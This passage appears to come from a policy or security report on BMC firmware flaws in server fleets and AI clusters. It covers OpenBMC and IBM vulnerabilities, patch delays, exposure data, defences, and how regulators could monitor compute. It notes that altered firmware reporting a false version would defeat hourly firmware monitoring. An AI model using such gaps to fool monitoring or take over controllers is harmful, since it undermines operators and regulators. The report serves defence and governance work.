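On 15 September 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code. Some let a person bypass the login, and others let a user gain higher privileges. According to Network World, one mistake in the login process could make the controller check a default key from OpenBMC's code instead of the user's password.

Network World lists Supermicro's newest generation, NVIDIA's BlueField, Intel, Google and other very large operators among the users of OpenBMC. A product on this list may not be vulnerable, because its maker may have changed the code or turned IPMI off. Cloudflare also uses OpenBMC, but it is not established whether the flaws affect its servers.

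In August, runZero held back technical details to give manufacturers time to respond. Moore's slides list ten of the 35 reserved CVE numbers, mostly without naming the product. It is unclear which of them belong to OpenBMC, which releases contain fixes and how each manufacturer has responded.

OpenBMC had a similar problem in 2021, even though anyone can read its code. Google's researchers found a login bypass in its network IPMI program, and the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

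IBM disclosed three other flaws in its own version of OpenBMC in 2026, with no established connection to runZero's work:

- IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* describes a flaw that let a read-only user become an administrator. IBM's fix for its newer line is version FW1110.30.
- IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7254* covers a flaw that let anyone on the network disrupt the controller's web service. Version FW1110.20 fixes it.
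- Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw in the update process that could let an administrator run code on the controller. It affects versions FW1060.00 to FW1060.80.

A verifier that collected readings over the network would probably ask for a read-only account, so the operator would not have to trust it with control of the servers. The first flaw would have let the verifier, or anyone who stole its password, take over every affected controller it monitored.

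### How long controllers go without updates

Measuring patch delay requires the date of each firmware release and the date each controller installed it. Moore's data give only the version installed at one moment, and only for an unusual group of 694 HPE controllers that still had their factory passwords. The controllers belonged to 84 organisations, and only six were on the public internet.

| Firmware | Controllers | Share |
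|---|---|---|
| Version 2.82, the last one HPE released for iLO 4 | 269 | 39% |
| Version 2.40 | 26 | 4% |
| Other or unrecorded versions | 399 | 57% |

The 26 controllers with version 2.40 had gone almost nine years without the fix that HPE released in August 2017 for the flaw it later blamed for iLOBleed.

Administrators who never changed a factory password probably also install fewer updates than others, so these figures likely exaggerate the delay across all servers. But 269 controllers had the latest firmware and still had a factory password, so installing updates does not guarantee secure settings. Most of the 694 were blades, thin servers that share an enclosure. Moore notes that administrators set these up through the enclosure instead of one controller at a time, which may explain why nobody changed the individual passwords.

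The security specialists quoted by SC Media blame poor ownership for much of the problem. They say that BMCs rarely appear in equipment lists or routine security scans, and that many companies configure them once and then forget them. These are industry opinions, not measurements, but they are consistent with the old firmware in Moore's sample.

Suppose a manufacturer releases its fix 37 days after a flaw becomes public, as Lenovo did with the MegaRAC flaw. If an AI company waits an average of 45 days for its next quarterly maintenance period, to avoid interrupting a training run, and then takes two weeks to update the whole fleet, the average server remains vulnerable for 89 days after disclosure. One such flaw a year would leave it vulnerable about a quarter of the time, and three with no overlap in their vulnerable periods, nearly three-quarters.

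A governance scheme could produce better data than Moore's snapshot. A program that read each server's firmware list every hour would record when the version changed, and a regulator could compare that date with the version's release date. This would work for honest operators, but not if altered firmware reported a false version, as iLOBleed did.

### How much of this applies to AI clusters

Even if every controller in Lava's scan belonged to an eight-GPU server, those servers would hold only about 295,000 GPUs. A single cluster of 100,000 GPUs in such servers would have 12,500 controllers, a third of the number Lava found. The real number of GPUs in exposed servers must be far lower than 295,000, because the scans also found many ordinary and outdated machines. Most large clusters therefore probably do not have their controllers on the public internet.

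Most of the controllers that internet scans find were exposed by mistake. If a controller that shares the host's network port loses its settings, it may automatically request an address on whatever network that port uses. Moore thinks this explains many of the exposed controllers. A large operator with dedicated management cables and automated checks should expose controllers this way less often than a small company.

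Moore also warns of survivor bias in the internet results, because the most easily attacked devices may already have disappeared from the internet. This could explain why such devices were less common there than on private networks.

His private sample includes machines that no internet scan could find, but it is a sample of runZero's customers, not a random selection. They may care more about security than the average company, or may have hired runZero because they knew they had problems. The sample also includes many old HPE servers that nobody would use to train a large model. We therefore don't know whether its 29% applies to AI clusters.

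There is some direct evidence of exposed AI hardware. Besides Lava's two servers, Network World reported that some of the devices affected by Moore's findings carried a million dollars' worth of GPUs and had a web login with no password. SecurityBrief reported that Lava's results included systems run by large companies and cloud providers. None of these accounts gives the number of exposed AI servers or their share of all AI servers.

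Large operators can also have vulnerable firmware that scans never find. Microsoft, for example, told the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC that its implementation was built on AMI's firmware and that it would use AMI's patch for an earlier IPMI flaw. A separate management network can keep outsiders from reaching such a flaw while the company prepares an update, but it does not remove the flaw.

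When the operator is under inspection, the most relevant flaws Moore found are those that require a login, because the operator already has one. The flaws that need no login received more attention. Neither survey measured how many AI servers would let their own administrators install altered firmware.

### Recommended defences and what they fix

Moore's recommendations deal mainly with outside attackers and tenants:

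| Defence | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off IPMI and use Redfish | The password weakness and the IPMI login flaws | Flaws in Redfish and the web interface |
| Set a unique username and a long random password on each controller | Password guessing from a disclosed hash | Flaws that bypass the login |
| Turn off the host's IPMI connection to the BMC | A tenant changing the controller's settings without a password | Attacks through other connections inside the server |
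| Give the BMC its own network port | Accidental exposure through the host's network | Attackers who are already on the management network |
| Put each controller on a separate virtual network | One compromised controller attacking the others | Attacks on the machines that manage all of them |

Lava also advises blocking IPMI traffic where a company's network meets the internet. This quickly protects every server behind that point, including those whose manufacturers have not released a fix.

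A serious flaw in the password-change function of Cisco's controllers let an outsider take over an administrator account, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026). Turning off IPMI would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in the web interface. Cisco released a fix but no workaround, so until owners installed the update, their main protection was restricting access to the management network.

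A monitoring scheme should take its readings over Redfish rather than IPMI, so that it does not make these defences harder to use. The Orfeo data centre collected its node power readings over IPMI, and Cloudflare's administrators read their GPU temperatures the same way. If a regulator required IPMI readings, operators would have to keep running a protocol that Moore advises them to turn off.

Cloud companies that rent out whole servers have a particular reason to disable the host's IPMI connection, because OpenBMC normally gives commands sent over it administrator privileges. Moore notes that some providers already do this. But some management tools on the host need the connection, and a company that disables it would have to replace them with tools that reach the BMC over the management network.

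Operators can check many of these settings with OOBscan, a free program that Moore released with his findings. It runs 116 checks and by default makes no destructive changes. A regulator could ask AI companies to run it on every controller and report how many failed each check. This would provide the figures for AI clusters that the two surveys lack. The regulator would need to repeat some of the scans itself, because an operator could leave its weakest servers out of the results.
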